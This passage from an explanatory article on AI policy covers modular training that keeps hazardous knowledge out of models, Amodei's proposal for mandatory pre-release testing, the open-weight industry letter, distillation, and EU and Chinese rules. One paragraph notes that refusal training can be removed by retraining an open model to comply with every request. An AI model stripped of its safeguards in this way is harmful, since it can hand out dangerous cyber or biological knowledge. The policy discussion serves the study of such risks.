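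Roland and colleagues also acknowledge that no method can cleanly separate a hazardous subject from a useful one if the two share most of their content, as hacking and programming do. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text but did not test them on practical tasks. They don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation, and they expect adding GRAM to a production system to take considerable work.

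### Policies that could change the incentive

Modular training makes it easier to leave dangerous capabilities out of a model, but a developer that bears little of the harm may still not do so. Governments could change that by making release depend on what a model can do. Amodei proposed this in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He opposed a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

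Such a rule would give filtering a commercial value it now lacks. In the illustration, the open-weight developer that bears a tenth of the harm prefers an unfiltered release by 9 units. Filtering would become the better choice if the developer expected to lose more than that from having to delay or cancel the release after failing a test. Amodei suggests that testing could show whether developers can make open models safer, and mentions the modular training research as a promising method.

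The effect would depend on which version of the model testers examine. If they test the model as its developer releases it, refusal training may be enough to pass, and the developer has little reason to remove knowledge. If they first retrain the model to comply with every request, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, only a loss of capability will help it pass. Amodei didn't specify in his statement which version would be tested.

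A test that allows for tampering would also be harder on open-weight developers, because only a closed-weight developer could argue that its classifiers and monitoring reduce the risk. This follows from a real difference between the two kinds of release, but it also favours Anthropic, which makes its money from closed models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei denies that protecting American AI companies from competition has ever been his goal. His commercial interest is a reason to examine the details of any testing scheme, but the case for testing doesn't depend on his motives.

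By early August, 235 companies had signed the industry letter defending open weights, including OpenAI, which joined late (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories argue that people can breach or misuse closed models too, that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure, and that publishing weights lets many researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

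The last argument is weaker for data filtering than for other safeguards. Outside researchers can discover that a published model contains too much knowledge about pathogens, but they can't go back and filter its training data. They can help more with the next model by testing whether the developer's filter worked, if the developer publishes enough about it. The signatories' opposition to prohibiting open weights is compatible with mandatory testing, but without a requirement like that, the harm would still fall mostly on other people.

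Companies also disagree about distillation. The letter defends it as a widely used way to improve models, while Amodei wants governments to act against industrial-scale distillation by companies. Distillation affects the incentive to filter because a closed-weight developer that sells dual-use knowledge may unintentionally supply it to open-weight rivals through its model's answers. Stricter limits on distillation would make it easier to sell the knowledge without also supplying it to rivals, but they would also protect closed-weight developers from competition.

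The European Union can already impose some costs on developers. According to TechCentral.ie, the European Commission can require assessments before release and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and an open licence doesn't exempt a model that poses systemic risks. For a large company, such a fine could outweigh the small commercial gain from leaving hazardous knowledge in an open model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has less influence over companies that don't sign it, and Meta has refused to.

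Chinese regulation may affect the incentive more directly, since several leading open-weight developers are based in China. In October 2026, about a week before Moonshot announced its restrictions, the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI technology for hacking. According to The Indian Express, the draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict tools that help find vulnerabilities. If the final rules treat published weights as an export, a Chinese developer that leaves hacking ability in an open model could be breaking the law. That would give it a strong reason to filter, regardless of what its customers wanted or who bore the harm.
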